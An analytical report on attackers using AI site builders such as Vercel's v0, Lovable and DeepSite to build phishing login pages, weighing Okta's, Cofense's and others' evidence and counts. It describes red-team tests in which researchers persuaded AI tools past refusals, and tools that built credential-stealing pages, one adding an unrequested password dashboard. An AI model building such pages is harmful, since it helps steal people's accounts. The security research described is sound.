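# The use of Vercel's v0 to build fake login pages for phishing

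## What did Okta find in July 2025?

On 1 July 2025 the American company Okta reported that attackers had used v0, an AI tool that turns written requests into working web pages, to copy real sign-in pages. These copies are phishing pages, which imitate trusted pages so that visitors enter passwords or other secrets, which then go to whoever put the page up. Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, wrote that the attackers could produce a working phishing site from simple text prompts, and that Okta's researchers had done the same. Vercel, which makes v0, blocked the sites Okta had identified.

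### Phishing pages, identity providers and v0

Phishing usually requires a lure, meaning the email, text message or phone call that sends someone to a link, and a page for the link to open. Criminals who cannot build the page themselves have long been able to get a phishing kit, which is a package of fake pages and the code that collects what victims enter. They can also rent a kit by subscription, with hosting and support, which is called phishing-as-a-service.

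Okta has described one of these services, which it calls VoidProxy. It has targeted Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts since at least January 2025. In a method known as adversary-in-the-middle, VoidProxy relays the victim's sign-in to the real site in real time and captures the resulting session, so a one-time code sent by text message does not stop it. Nothing in Okta's public account of the v0 pages suggests that they relayed sign-ins or captured sessions.

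Okta had reason to look closely at fake sign-in pages because it is an identity provider, a company that runs the sign-in for many of an organisation's applications. An employee signs in once through Okta and can then open email, shared files, the customer database and any other connected application. This arrangement, called single sign-on, spares people from needing a separate password for each, but it also means that a thief who steals one set of credentials (the user name, password and any codes used to sign in) can get into many applications.

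Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, described a later wave of attacks in *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026). Extortionists using the name ShinyHunters combined phone calls with fake pages in the victim company's branding to steal single sign-on credentials. They then enrolled their own devices in the victim's multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for something besides a password at sign-in. Mandiant's researchers thought the attackers chose their target companies deliberately but, once inside, used whatever applications they could get into. What they could reach depended on the permissions of the single compromised session, according to the passage quoted in Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026). The attacks did not exploit a flaw in the vendors' software. In November 2026, Okta tied a still-active phone-phishing group with earlier links to ShinyHunters to a new site for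 leaking stolen data, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026).

Vercel hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building them. Its tool v0 takes a description in ordinary language and generates the code and visible interface for anything from a simple landing page to a complete application. According to Vercel's guide *v0*, users can start for free and deploy anything they create with the tool to Vercel. The tool was at v0.dev when Okta published its findings. SiliconANGLE's *Vercel's v0.app launches, allowing anyone to create and deploy a working app* (2025) reported that Vercel renamed it v0.app in August 2025. Harvey (2025), in *Non-Developers Can Build Apps Faster Than Ever, Thanks to Vercel*, put its users at more than 3.5 million.

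v0 both generates a page and puts it online. Vercel offers each new project an address under its own domain, vercel.app, or lets the user attach a custom domain instead, according to the November 2026 version of its instructions, *Deployments*. Vercel also gives vercel.app addresses to sites that people wrote by hand or with other tools. So a fake sign-in page at a vercel.app address is certainly on Vercel's servers, but the address alone is not evidence that v0 made it. Much of the confusion about which brands the attackers copied with v0 comes from treating the address as evidence.

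### From one page to several

Okta's investigation began with a single phishing site aimed at one of its customers. Over the weeks it lasted, Okta's researchers saw attackers use v0 to put up new sites aimed at other technology platforms. This account comes from the Axios article *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*. Axios had the report before anyone else and interviewed Brett Winterford, the vice president in charge of Okta's threat intelligence team. Neither Axios nor Okta dated the first site, but if the investigation took weeks and ended in publication on 1 July, the site was online by June 2025 at the latest.

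Okta's researchers then tried v0 themselves, in a video they shared with Axios. They asked in one sentence for a copy of Okta's login page, and v0 returned a convincing one. They did not disguise the request or break it into harmless-looking parts, so whatever safeguards v0 had at the time did not catch a plain request to copy a well-known security company's login page.

The video shows that someone could have made the phishing pages this way, but it is weaker evidence about what the attackers did. It cannot show that a particular page was made this way, or that the attackers were satisfied with a first attempt. Okta also did not say whether its copy only looked right or could also collect a password and send it on, as a phishing page must.

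The most repeated number in the case is "30 seconds", but its origin is somewhat unclear. Axios reported in its headline and opening line that hackers were building these pages in as little as 30 seconds, and credited Okta's researchers. The figure does not appear in the post by Bordjiba and De la Hoz. Two days later, *AI-Generated Phishing Sites Mimic Okta, Microsoft 365 in New Threat Campaign* (Abdullahi, 2025) presented it as a result of Okta's investigation. *AI-powered tools accelerate phishing threats, Okta warns* (Harme, 2025) gave the time as "a matter of seconds" in one paragraph and "within minutes" in another.

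The 30-second figure is a reporter's paraphrase of a best case, and nobody has published a measurement behind it. Axios presumably got it from someone at Okta or from the video, and it is unclear what was timed. Vercel says in a quickstart guide for v0 that publishing a finished project usually takes 30 to 60 seconds on its own, so the figure probably covers generating the page but not putting it online. The extra time would hardly matter to a phisher.

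### Which brands did the attackers copy?

Okta's post describes the targets in two different ways. Bordjiba and De la Hoz first wrote that attackers had used v0 to build replicas of the sign-in pages of "multiple brands, including an Okta customer", whom they did not name. They later added that attackers had used Vercel's platform to *host* phishing sites imitating Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency companies, but did not say how those sites were built.

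Okta's press release, in the version published on Scoop as *Okta Observes Weaponisation Of AI Tool V0 In Phishing Campaigns*, said attackers had used v0 to develop and host fake sign-in pages for Okta, Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency companies. Most of the trade press repeated this account. Abdullahi and Harme both list Microsoft 365, Okta and cryptocurrency firms as brands that attackers had copied with v0, and Techzine's *Fraudulent login screens have never looked this credible* also includes Microsoft 365 and crypto sites among the v0 replicas. Axios separated the Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency fakes from the v0 replicas, describing them only as sites on Vercel that Okta had found during the investigation.

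The narrower version deserves more trust because the people who did the research wrote it, and it agrees with what Axios reported after talking to Winterford. A press release is a poor source for the distinction between making a page and hosting one. Okta's staff may have known more than the researchers put in the public post, and v0 may have produced the Microsoft 365 pages, but the press release is the only source for that claim about v0.

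A second mismatch is that Axios reported that at least one of the attackers' pages copied Okta's own login portal, while the post mentions only an Okta customer. Both may well be describing the same page. Companies that use Okta send their staff to a sign-in page that Okta runs, often with the employer's logo on it, so a fake of that page would both imitate Okta and target the customer. Axios mentioned both a fake Okta sign-in page and a site aimed at one of Okta's customers, without explaining how the two were related. Okta has not publicly clarified this.

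The researchers' demonstration adds to the confusion because it was also a copy of Okta's login page. Abdullahi moves directly from the video to "the cloned sites" and the logos stored with them, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the researchers' test for the attackers' work.

### Why the logos were on Vercel too

A web page can load its images from a different server than its text. Okta found that the attackers had kept the copied company logos and other resources for the pages on Vercel's infrastructure as well.

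Bordjiba and De la Hoz wrote that attackers sometimes keep everything on one trusted platform to make the site appear more legitimate and to give defenders less to notice. A page that loads all its parts from Vercel avoids two ways of being detected. If a fake page instead loads its logo from the real company's servers, the request appears in the logs of the content delivery network (the servers that hand out a site's images and other files), and the company can see that a strange site is using its logo. If the logo comes from a server already known for crime, security software may react to that server.

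The explanation makes sense of what attackers gain, but it is less clear whether these attackers planned it. A new v0 project automatically gets a matching project on Vercel, according to Vercel's guide, and v0 publishes there by default. Someone who asked v0 for a page with a logo and then published it could easily have ended up with everything in one place without thinking about detection. The Hacker News, in *Vercel v0 AI Tool* (2025), sensibly called evasion only the likely purpose.

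### What Okta did not publish

No public account names the attackers. Okta did not attribute the pages to a known group or give the attackers' country or motive. The press release refers to "a cluster of phishing activity", which suggests that the sites had something in common, but Okta did not say what. One person could have made them, or several unconnected people.

Okta did not say how many brands or sites on Vercel were involved, describing both only as "multiple." Harme wrote of an "uptick" in the use of v0 for phishing, but Okta's post contains no earlier or later figures to compare.

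The most important gap in the public account is how Okta knew that v0 had made the pages. A Vercel address would not prove it, for the reason given above. Generated code might carry recognisable traces, or Vercel, which worked with Okta on the case, might have checked its own records, but both are guesses. Okta put its detailed advisory in a security portal that only its customers can open, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since Okta publicly named another company's product and Vercel's chief information security officer, Ty Sbano, did not dispute the finding. He responded by telling Axios that v0 "can be misused" like any powerful tool, which does not confirm that v0 made these particular pages.

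It is also unknown whether the pages fooled anyone. Winterford told Axios that Okta did not yet have evidence of attackers harvesting credentials through the sites. Okta was well placed to notice stolen logins to its own service but much less able to see what people might have typed into a fake cryptocurrency site, so the lack of evidence is moderately reassuring about Okta's customers but little reassurance about anyone else. Techzine's article also mentions ransomware and the sale of stolen logins on the dark web, which can follow phishing attacks in general, but Okta reported neither in this case.

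### What was new about it

Winterford told Axios that this was the first time Okta had seen cybercriminals use a generative AI tool to create the phishing infrastructure itself, meaning the website that the victim lands on. Okta had previously seen them use such tools to write the contents of emails or other lures. His claim was narrower than some of the headlines because it covered only what Okta had seen, and the company sees more of the attacks on sign-in systems than of other online crime.

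In Okta's press release, Winterford called the case an "expected turning point" and said the company had anticipated that attackers would move from AI-written lures to AI-built sites. The same statement recommended passwordless sign-in, which Okta sells. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about how Okta characterized the case, but not for rejecting the observation itself.

A phishing kit takes some effort to set up, as The Hacker News pointed out, whereas a person with no coding skill can type a request into v0, or into one of its copies on GitHub, and get a page back. Bordjiba and De la Hoz concluded that attackers were "actively experimenting with and weaponizing" leading AI tools, and that a tool like v0 increases the speed and scale of phishing operations. The handful of sites they described supports the claim that attackers were experimenting. They offered no numbers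 for the increase in scale, which was still a prediction in July 2025.

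## How much work does a tool like v0 save a phisher?

Okta's researchers documented attackers using v0 to make fake login pages and put them online. Bordjiba and De la Hoz argued that this especially helps newcomers, who can now make convincing pages quickly. How much it helps them depends on how hard those two steps were before v0 and how much work remains once the page is online.

### The stages of a phishing operation

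A phisher has to make a page, host it, get people to open it, collect what they type, get past MFA if the account has it, and then use the account. AI site builders such as v0 make and host the page. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) pointed out that even someone who has a phishing kit needs some skill with servers, domain names and certificates to run it. An AI site builder handles all of that when the user publishes.

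A page generator like v0 doesn't save a phisher the work of reaching victims. In June 2026 Google sued a China-based network that it calls the Outsider Enterprise, which sells a kit for phishing by text message. According to PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit*, Google alleges that one group in the network maintains the software and page templates, and another compiles lists of targets from public records, social media and old data breaches. A third group allegedly runs the SIM cards and modems that send the texts, and a fourth cashes out what the victims lose. The volume of texts explains this specialization. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports that the network sent Android users 2.5 million messages with links to its sites in two weeks of May 2026.

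A copied login page can't steal passwords until code behind the form stores them or sends them somewhere. AI site builders can write that code too. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes a fake UPS site that attackers built with Lovable, a competitor of v0. The site sent card details and personal information to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. It also prompted victims for the security codes they received by text message, so a generated page can help defeat MFA. But these codes expire quickly, so the attacker has to use each one at the real site right away. There is no public evidence that the attackers in Okta's case got this far with v0.

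The attacker still has to do all the work of using the account, just as the extortionists Mandiant described had to find the data and get it out after signing in.

### Copying a login page was already easy

Phishers don't need AI to copy a login page. A browser has to download a page's HTML (its text and structure) and CSS (its styling) to display it, so anyone can save both. Krebs on Security described most phishing sites as little more than static copies of popular login pages. Proofpoint's researchers wrote that cloning a site's HTML and CSS had always been possible, and that the time went into making something new, either to impersonate a known brand or to pose as a legitimate business.

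The best-known example in the v0 case is therefore weak evidence that the tool saves much work. In Okta's demonstration, a one-sentence prompt produced a copy of an existing login page, which phishers could already make by cloning. v0 still saves some effort, because a cloned page often stops working when moved off its original server, and the copier has to know how to repair the form. But someone with basic web skills can do that in an afternoon, and most phishers already avoided the work by using kits.

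A convincing page doesn't require generative AI either. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) described recent campaigns using LogoKit, a phishing kit that builds a different page for each victim. The link in the email contains the victim's address, which a script on the page uses to identify the employer's domain. The script then fetches the employer's logo and a live screenshot of its website from ordinary commercial web services, and uses the screenshot as the background to a login form. The page sends whatever the victim types to a Telegram bot, then redirects the victim to the real website, where they probably assume they mistyped the first time.

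Phishing pages used live screenshots of victims' sites earlier than Infosecurity Magazine's *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time* suggests. The article presented the screenshots as the change in LogoKit since 2021, when the security company RiskIQ named the kit. *Phishing Page Branded with Your Corporate Website* (Mertens, 2023) described a phishing page that used the same technique in February 2023, before Vercel had released v0.

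LogoKit puts a login box in front of a picture of the company's public website, so an employee who signs in every morning might notice that the page looks wrong. v0 can imitate the actual sign-in page, but LogoKit makes a new page for every victim without a prompt.

### Kits that get past MFA

A static copy of a login page, whether a person or an AI tool made it, can collect a password but cannot complete the sign-in. Adversary-in-the-middle services such as VoidProxy can complete it because they relay the sign-in to the real site. Microsoft (2026) gave details of Tycoon2FA, a similar service that appeared in August 2023.

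Tycoon2FA's fake page shows the victim the same MFA challenge that the real Microsoft or Google sign-in sends. Once the victim completes it, the real service issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in, and Tycoon2FA captures the cookie. Resetting the password does not lock the attacker out unless someone also revokes the active session.

Another service, Starkiller, opens the real login page in a browser on the attacker's server and relays it to the victim, according to Krebs on Security. A phisher who uses it doesn't need an AI tool to make a fake page.

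The table compares what an AI site builder offers a phisher with what Tycoon2FA's customers got, going by Microsoft's description.

| Stage | AI site builder | Tycoon2FA |
|---|---|---|
| Making the page | Any brand, from a written request | Templates for widely used services |
| Hosting | Included, often at the builder's own domain | Included, at addresses that often lasted one to three days |
| Reaching victims | Not included | Email templates and attachments, but no sending |
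| Collecting credentials | Possible with Lovable; not documented for the v0 pages | Included, with a dashboard |
| Getting past MFA | Can ask for a code, which soon expires | Relays the sign-in and captures the session |
| Using the account | Not included | Supplies the captured session |
| Price | Free to start | From $120 for ten days or $350 for a month |

Attackers can also combine an AI site builder with a phishing kit. Proofpoint found emails linking to innocent-looking pages built with Lovable. The pages showed a simple puzzle and then sent anyone who solved it to a page where the Tycoon kit was used to steal login details.

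Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) counted 11,199 phishing attempts with the Tycoon kit against Microsoft customers that sign in through Okta in July 2025, when the v0 report came out. There is no matching count for the v0 sites, and attempts and sites are different units, but a security team at one of those companies had much more reason to worry about Tycoon. Okta's count had fallen to 631 by April 2026, after an international police operation against Tycoon in March.

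Some of Tycoon's customers seem to have moved to device-code phishing, which does not need a copied login page. Microsoft lets people sign in on a television or similar device by typing a short code into a web page on their phone or computer. An attacker starts such a sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code at Microsoft's real site. The victim completes MFA there, and Microsoft gives the attacker access to the victim's account.

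EvilTokens is a service that packages this method. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) put its subscription tiers at $600 to $1,500, citing the security company Huntress. Flare's *What is EvilTokens?* listed the price as $1,500 for access to the control panel plus $500 a month. In Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, 1,380% is the rise in all device-code phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, but SC Media's headline attributes the whole rise to EvilTokens.

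For that money, customers get help with the stages that v0 doesn't help with. mnemonic's *EvilTokens* lists tools for sending email and features that appear designed to search a stolen mailbox for financial conversations. It also notes that the victim usually sees a page that imitates a service such as SharePoint or DocuSign and displays the code. The attack therefore still uses a fake page, but the page is simple and the victim never types a password into it.

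Security companies have said that nearly all of these products open phishing to beginners. Microsoft said this about Tycoon2FA, Abnormal AI about Starkiller, mnemonic about EvilTokens and Proofpoint about Lovable. Huntress's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios in *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) that with this much automation "you don't have to be a systems engineer". If they are all right, the barrier was already low when v0 came along. The Outsider kit costs as little as $88 a week and comes with more than 290 page templates, so getting a page for free cannot save an established phisher very much.

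### What researchers built when they tried

The case for treating AI site builders as a serious phishing risk rests on tests. Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025) measured how well ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable resisted someone with no technical skill who wanted to run a scam. Guardio sells protection against phishing. The planned scam was a text message leading to a fake Microsoft login page. Guardio's researchers opened free accounts and gave each product scripted prompts from the same decision tree. When a product refused, they tried scripted forms of persuasion, such as claiming to be a security researcher.

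The researchers first asked each product for the whole scam. In later rounds, they asked for improvements to the page's likeness to the original, detection avoidance, hosting, credential collection, and the wording of the messages. They awarded up to 380 points in total, based on how far each product complied and how useful its output would be to a scammer. They then converted the total to a ten-point scale and reversed it, so that 10 means highly resistant.

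ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. If the conversion was a simple proportion, Lovable collected about 312 of the 380 points, Claude about 217 and ChatGPT about 76. Lovable produced a live page at the first request. It initially declined to store the stolen data, but it supplied the code when the researchers asked for that separately, and added an unrequested dashboard of captured passwords. Claude wrote much of the necessary code after some persuasion and suggested Vercel, among other places, to host the result. ChatGPT's first page had no working submit button.

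The scores combine willingness with ability, so a product that complies but produces poor results looks safer than it is. The imagined scammer was a beginner, but the script was written by professionals who knew which parts a phishing operation needs, including many that a real beginner might never think to ask for.

Guardio did not test v0, and v0's score can't be inferred from Lovable's because each company sets its own safeguards. The scores also date from April 2025. Lovable added checks that July, and the models behind ChatGPT and Claude have changed several times since April. Guardio called the benchmark version 1.0 and planned to extend it to more products.

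In a simpler test in 2025, Proofpoint's researchers needed only one or two prompts to get fully working phishing sites from Lovable, including the code behind the forms. Lovable refused none of their requests and added deceptive wording of its own to encourage visitors to respond. This answers part of the sceptic's objection, because Lovable supplied the part that collects the data as well as the front of the page, which is all a phisher gets from cloning.

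The academic study *PhishGen* (2026) compared phishing sites written by large language models with real phishing kits, and measured how often the generated sites could capture and store credentials. OpenAI's GPT 4.1, a mainstream commercial model from April 2025, succeeded between 86.3% and 94.1% of the time. "Uncensored" models, which lack the usual safety restrictions, were the most likely to produce output, but their success rate rarely exceeded 45.4% and their pages looked worse.

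In the comparison with kits, three strong models produced working sites 70.9% to 89.7% of the time. This was a higher rate than the kits achieved, but the generated sites were less complete on average. The result does not show that a language model beats a Tycoon2FA subscription, because the kits that researchers can collect may include broken and abandoned ones, and capturing a password is an easier test than relaying a sign-in.

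### Copies of v0, and kits that use AI

Okta also found public copies of v0 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with guides to building similar tools. Axios concluded that attackers could keep generating phishing sites even if Vercel cracked down. That is true to the extent that Vercel cannot switch off software running on someone else's computer.

A copy of v0 still needs a language model to write the pages. The company behind a commercial model can refuse the request or close the account. *PhishGen* suggests that fewer of the pages will work if the copy uses an uncensored model, at least until such models catch up. The user also has to install the copy and find hosting, and someone who can do that was probably not the beginner whom v0 helped most. Okta reported that the copies existed but did not report any attacker using one.

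The Outsider kit shows a more practical way for criminals to use AI. According to Google's complaint, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the kit's makers teach customers to have an AI tool write a "shell website" and paste the code into Outsider. The kit then turns the shell into a site that steals information. Google said the instructions cover its own Gemini model and that the requests look like ordinary programming questions. Outsider already had hundreds of templates, so the instructions suggest that customers wanted pages the templates did not cover.

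Other criminal services use AI at different stages. Athena StealthRoute, which Abnormal AI's researchers first noticed in August 2026, has an "AI Studio" with six functions. According to *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026), five produce lures and related materials, and the sixth produces harmless-looking content to show to security scanners. Athena sends victims on to other services for the credential theft itself. Abnormal AI counted about 89,700 messages with the platform's link pattern in the six months to 9 October.

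BlueKit first appeared on a criminal forum in April 2026. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) reported that by September it offered ready-made pages for 97 brands in 176 variants, all run from a single dashboard. A customer who wants a fake Amazon or Gmail page can pick one from the library instead of generating one.

### Who gains most

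An established phisher targeting Microsoft 365 accounts gains little from v0, because phishing kits already include the login pages and the relay that gets past MFA matters more than the design. A beginner with no money or criminal contacts gains more, because v0 is free to start and requires no purchase from a stranger on Telegram. The beginner still has to get people to visit the page, and will mostly collect either passwords that MFA makes useless or card numbers and other details that are valuable on their own.

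Attackers may gain the most if they already have the other skills and want a page that no kit offers, such as one company's branded sign-in page. People who phish by phone fit this description. They contact the victim themselves and can ask for the MFA code during the call, so a plain page with the right logo is enough. Okta's case began with a page aimed at a single customer, which is consistent with phone phishing, though Okta did not report any phone calls.

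Measuring how much work v0 saves would take a different kind of test from those done so far. Researchers could ask people without coding experience to build a page that captures a dummy password, giving some v0, some a cloning tool and some a phishing kit, and record how many succeed and how long they take. For real attacks, it would help to know whether AI-built pages target companies that the kits do not cover, and whether the people behind them had run phishing sites before. Vercel's account records for the sites it blocked could help answer both questions and show how many attempts each page took.

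## How common have phishing pages made with AI site builders become?

Phishing on AI site builders has grown a lot since early 2025, but nobody has worked out what share of all phishing it makes up. Most published figures are counts of phishing pages by web address, which shows who hosted a page but often not which tool made it.

### How researchers can tell which tool made a page

A count of vercel.app addresses includes pages made without v0 and misses pages that an attacker made with v0 but put on another domain.

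Such a count would have missed a fake Malwarebytes site on a lookalike domain registered in 2019. Spam comments on unrelated websites led people to the site, which took payments through PayPal. According to Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026), the page's HTML contained a meta tag, a label that browsers do not display, pointing to v0. *Vibe Coding* (2026), by the intelligence company KELA, describes a similar slip on fake login pages for a government agency, also on lookalike domains. The attackers had left Lovable's logo as the favicon, the small icon in a browser tab.

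Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites, confirmed that AI had helped make some cryptocurrency phishing pages by finding leftover prompt text in them. Some also contained the model's warnings about phishing. Such traces are good evidence, but a careful attacker can remove them, so the confirmed cases are a minimum. In Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*, Luke Wood of Netcraft said that telling whether AI made a site is "not an exact science". Wood said the usual clue is the free subdomain that a builder assigns to each new site. That clue works fairly well for Lovable, which hosts its users' sites on lovable.app, but badly for Vercel.

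### Attacks on Vercel that needed no AI

About a week before Okta's report, the security company CyberArmor documented emails that led to a fake Adobe PDF viewer hosted on Vercel. Anyone who clicked to download the document instead got LogMeIn, a remote-access program that let the attackers control the computer. Securitricks' *Cybercriminals Abusing Vercel to Deliver Remote Access Malware* (2025), a summary of the findings, reports more than 28 campaigns against over 1,271 users in two months.

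The operation was still running between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* (2026). By then the emails also threatened lawsuits and the removal of Facebook pages. Cloudflare's researchers thought the attackers were using vercel.app because email filters and recipients tend to trust it. They did not mention AI, and a page with a PDF icon and a download button is easy to build without it.

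Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight* describes a larger set of attacks. From December 2025 to May 2026, Kaseya's email filter INKY blocked at least 6,283 emails to more than 2,030 organisations, all leading to fake login pages at vercel.app addresses. Nearly all of the emails belonged to one campaign, which warned businesses that Facebook was about to suspend their accounts. Two other campaigns, which used a construction bid and a Canadian tax slip, accounted for 26 emails and 4 emails. v0 may have made some of these pages, but Kaseya wrote only about Vercel's free hosting.

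### The first counts, in 2025

Proofpoint published the first large figures in August 2025, reporting that it had flagged tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses in emails every month since February. One campaign that February sent hundreds of thousands of messages and reached more than 5,000 organisations. It used Lovable only for the puzzle pages described above, and the Tycoon kit stole the login details.

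Because Lovable hosts what its users build, this figure comes closer to counting generated pages than any count of vercel.app addresses could. It still overstates how many pages attackers generated, because Proofpoint counted addresses and one site can have many. Lovable also let anyone copy, or "remix", a project made on a free account. The fake UPS site came from one of these public projects, so another phisher could have copied it and changed the branding and the Telegram details with a chat prompt.

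Trend Micro published a much smaller count in September 2025. It counted only fake captcha pages, which work like the puzzle pages in the Tycoon campaign. An automated scanner often detects only the puzzle. Trend Micro found 52 of these sites on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify, another hosting company. It suggested that Vercel might have had more than Lovable because it was older and attackers knew it better. This is a plausible reason to choose Vercel as a host, but it has little to do with v0, and Trend Micro did not identify any of the 52 sites as made with v0.

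The two companies' totals cannot be added together because at least one Lovable site appears in both published lists. Trend Micro reports that the attacks increased sharply from February to April 2025, fell over the next few months and spiked again in August. Comparing only two months could therefore give a misleading trend.

The largest count from 2025 came from Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025), a study of 40 AI site builders, reported that Gen had blocked about 140,000 "AI-generated" websites between January and August, roughly 580 a day. Nearly half were ordinary phishing pages imitating sign-in pages such as Microsoft's or Gmail's, and about a quarter involved cryptocurrency.

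AI probably did not generate all 140,000 sites. Many of the examples Rubín and colleagues listed are on Webflow, Squarespace and Odoo addresses, and those platforms let people build sites by hand long before they added AI features. The researchers did not explain how they separated the generated sites from the rest. They most likely counted every malicious site they saw on platforms that offer AI generation, which would make 140,000 an upper limit on the number of AI-generated malicious sites Gen saw there. Most of the sites also seem to have reached few people, since Gen said it had protected nearly 190,000 users from them, or fewer than two per site on average.

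Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted the AI services that attackers had misused for phishing by type, using data up to spring 2025. Website generators made up about 40% and writing assistants about 30%. Malwarebytes gave a matching figure, writing that roughly 40% of the abuse in one analysis of AI-assisted phishing involved website generators. The 40% figure has caused misunderstanding because it is a share of the misuse of AI services, and does not measure how common website generators are in phishing as a whole.

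The number of phishing pages hosted on AI services is not a reliable measure of how many were made with AI. Unit 42 looked at phishing pages hosted on AI writing assistants and found "no clear signs of AI involvement" in them. The attackers were mostly using the services as free hosting. The May 2025 pages that Unit 42 attributed to an AI site builder were a crude coupon offer and a gift-card promotion that linked to credential-stealing sites elsewhere. Unit 42 thought these pages might not fool most people.

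### Cofense's report on v0

The main follow-up to Okta's work on v0 was *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026), which appeared on 6 May 2026. DeHarty, writing for Cofense, which sells phishing defences, said that attackers were using Vercel to produce large numbers of realistic phishing sites.

The report includes a demonstration much like Okta's. DeHarty asked v0 for a realistic Microsoft sign-in page, and v0 built one and displayed a preview without requiring an account or payment. Vercel required a sign-in only to go further. Ten months after Okta's report, v0 still imitated one of the most heavily phished login pages in the world. Like Okta's video, the demonstration does not show how any attacker made a page.

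DeHarty then described several real campaigns. In one, someone posing as a Nike recruiter wrote to schedule an interview. Other versions used Adidas, Ferrari and Louis Vuitton. The victim typically saw a calendar invitation, followed by a fake Facebook or Google login. The Adidas version instead showed a copy of the company's careers page before the login, and it was connected to a Telegram bot, which can notify an attacker as soon as someone enters a password. A fake Spotify page sent the victim's credentials to the attacker and then asked for credit card details. Another campaign copied Microsoft's sign-in page.

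If v0 made these pages, they go well beyond what Okta described, because at least some were set up to deliver stolen credentials. DeHarty stated that the attackers had created the job scam's calendar and login pages with "Vercel's GenAI product", but did not say how Cofense knew. The report mentions no meta tag, leftover prompt or record from Vercel. The evidence may be in the detailed campaign reports that Cofense keeps in its threat-intelligence platform.

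Cofense may have assumed that pages were made with v0 because they were hosted on Vercel. DeHarty's first sentence calls Vercel an "Artificial Intelligence (AI) web development tool", and the report often uses "Vercel" for both the hosting and v0. Its chart of the "Vercel usage" that Cofense saw from 2022 to 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Vercel did not release v0 until 2023, so the first part of the chart must show something else, presumably phishing hosted on Vercel. Abuse of Vercel may well have "increased significantly over time", as DeHarty wrote, but the chart does not separate the effect of v0 from the growing popularity of free hosting among phishers.

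News coverage dropped this distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Spot Uptick in Use of Vercel for Phishing Campaigns* described the campaigns as based around v0 and reported the increase in abuse without adding any figures or checks of its own. Outsiders can still verify very few v0 cases. Malwarebytes' fake site, with its meta tag, is better documented than any campaign in Cofense's or Okta's report.

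### Later counts, to November 2026

The largest count of cloud-hosted phishing comes from the Russian security company Kaspersky, which found more than 390,000 phishing pages on cloud platforms and decentralized networks from August 2025 to July 2026. Kaspersky published the count in *How legitimate cloud platforms enable phishers to bypass MFA* on its research site, Securelist. Cloudflare Pages had the largest share of phishing links, at 24.9%, followed by Vercel at 13.8%. If Vercel's share of pages was the same, it would have hosted around 54,000 of them.

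GitHub Pages, at 13.7%, was almost level with Vercel. It publishes files that users supply and does not generate sites from prompts. Its ranking suggests that free hosting on a respectable domain is enough to attract phishers, and that Vercel would probably rank high even without v0. Securelist attributed the rankings of Cloudflare and Vercel to their free plans, automatic security certificates and fast worldwide delivery.

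Lovable is missing from Kaspersky's top ten, where the tenth-place platform accounted for only 1.0%. That is hard to reconcile with Proofpoint's count of tens of thousands of addresses a month. Kaspersky may not have included Lovable among the platforms it studied, or Lovable's safeguards may have worked. The two companies also monitor different customers and count different things, so both figures could be correct.

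The clearest distinction between phishing pages generated by an AI site builder and those only hosted on its platform came in November 2026, from a much smaller sample. Hunter Schwartz of Aikido Security found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that also lets anyone publish small web applications called Spaces. *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that attackers had built 29 of them with DeepSite, Hugging Face's AI site builder. The 42 pages imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal. According to *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, Aikido reported the pages on 16 October and all were paused or offline by 29 October.

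Schwartz had prompts that the attackers typed into DeepSite, which are stronger evidence than a web address or a forgotten logo. A count based on addresses alone would have attributed 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face to DeepSite instead of 29, an overstatement of 45%. The error for Vercel is probably larger, since far more people use it to host sites they made without v0.

Forty-two pages is also very few for a platform of that size. At about the same time, the software-security company JFrog found 3,501 Spaces advertising fake game cheats, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). At least one of the installers contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. Those Spaces were bait for malware, not phishing pages, and there is no indication that DeepSite built them.

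### How fast it has grown, and AI's share of phishing

The best evidence of growth comes from Netcraft, because it followed the same platforms over time. One AI site builder received fewer than 250 abuse reports in January 2025 and more than 4,000 a month by October. On another platform, attacks that used AI-based tools rose over roughly a year from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft did not name either platform, so it is unclear whether v0 was one of them.

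Better reporting alone cannot explain increases as large as 16 and 150 times. But AI site builders were also gaining legitimate users quickly in this period, and Netcraft did not say how many sites the two platforms hosted in total. Phishing could have grown at the same rate as everything else on them, in which case the increases would not by themselves show that the builders' safeguards were getting worse.

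Wood also said that fraudsters were increasingly using these tools to copy the login pages of human resources software, benefits portals and other outside services that a company's employees trust but the public may not know. Netcraft gave no figures for this increase, but it fits the argument that AI site builders help most with pages that phishing kits do not offer.

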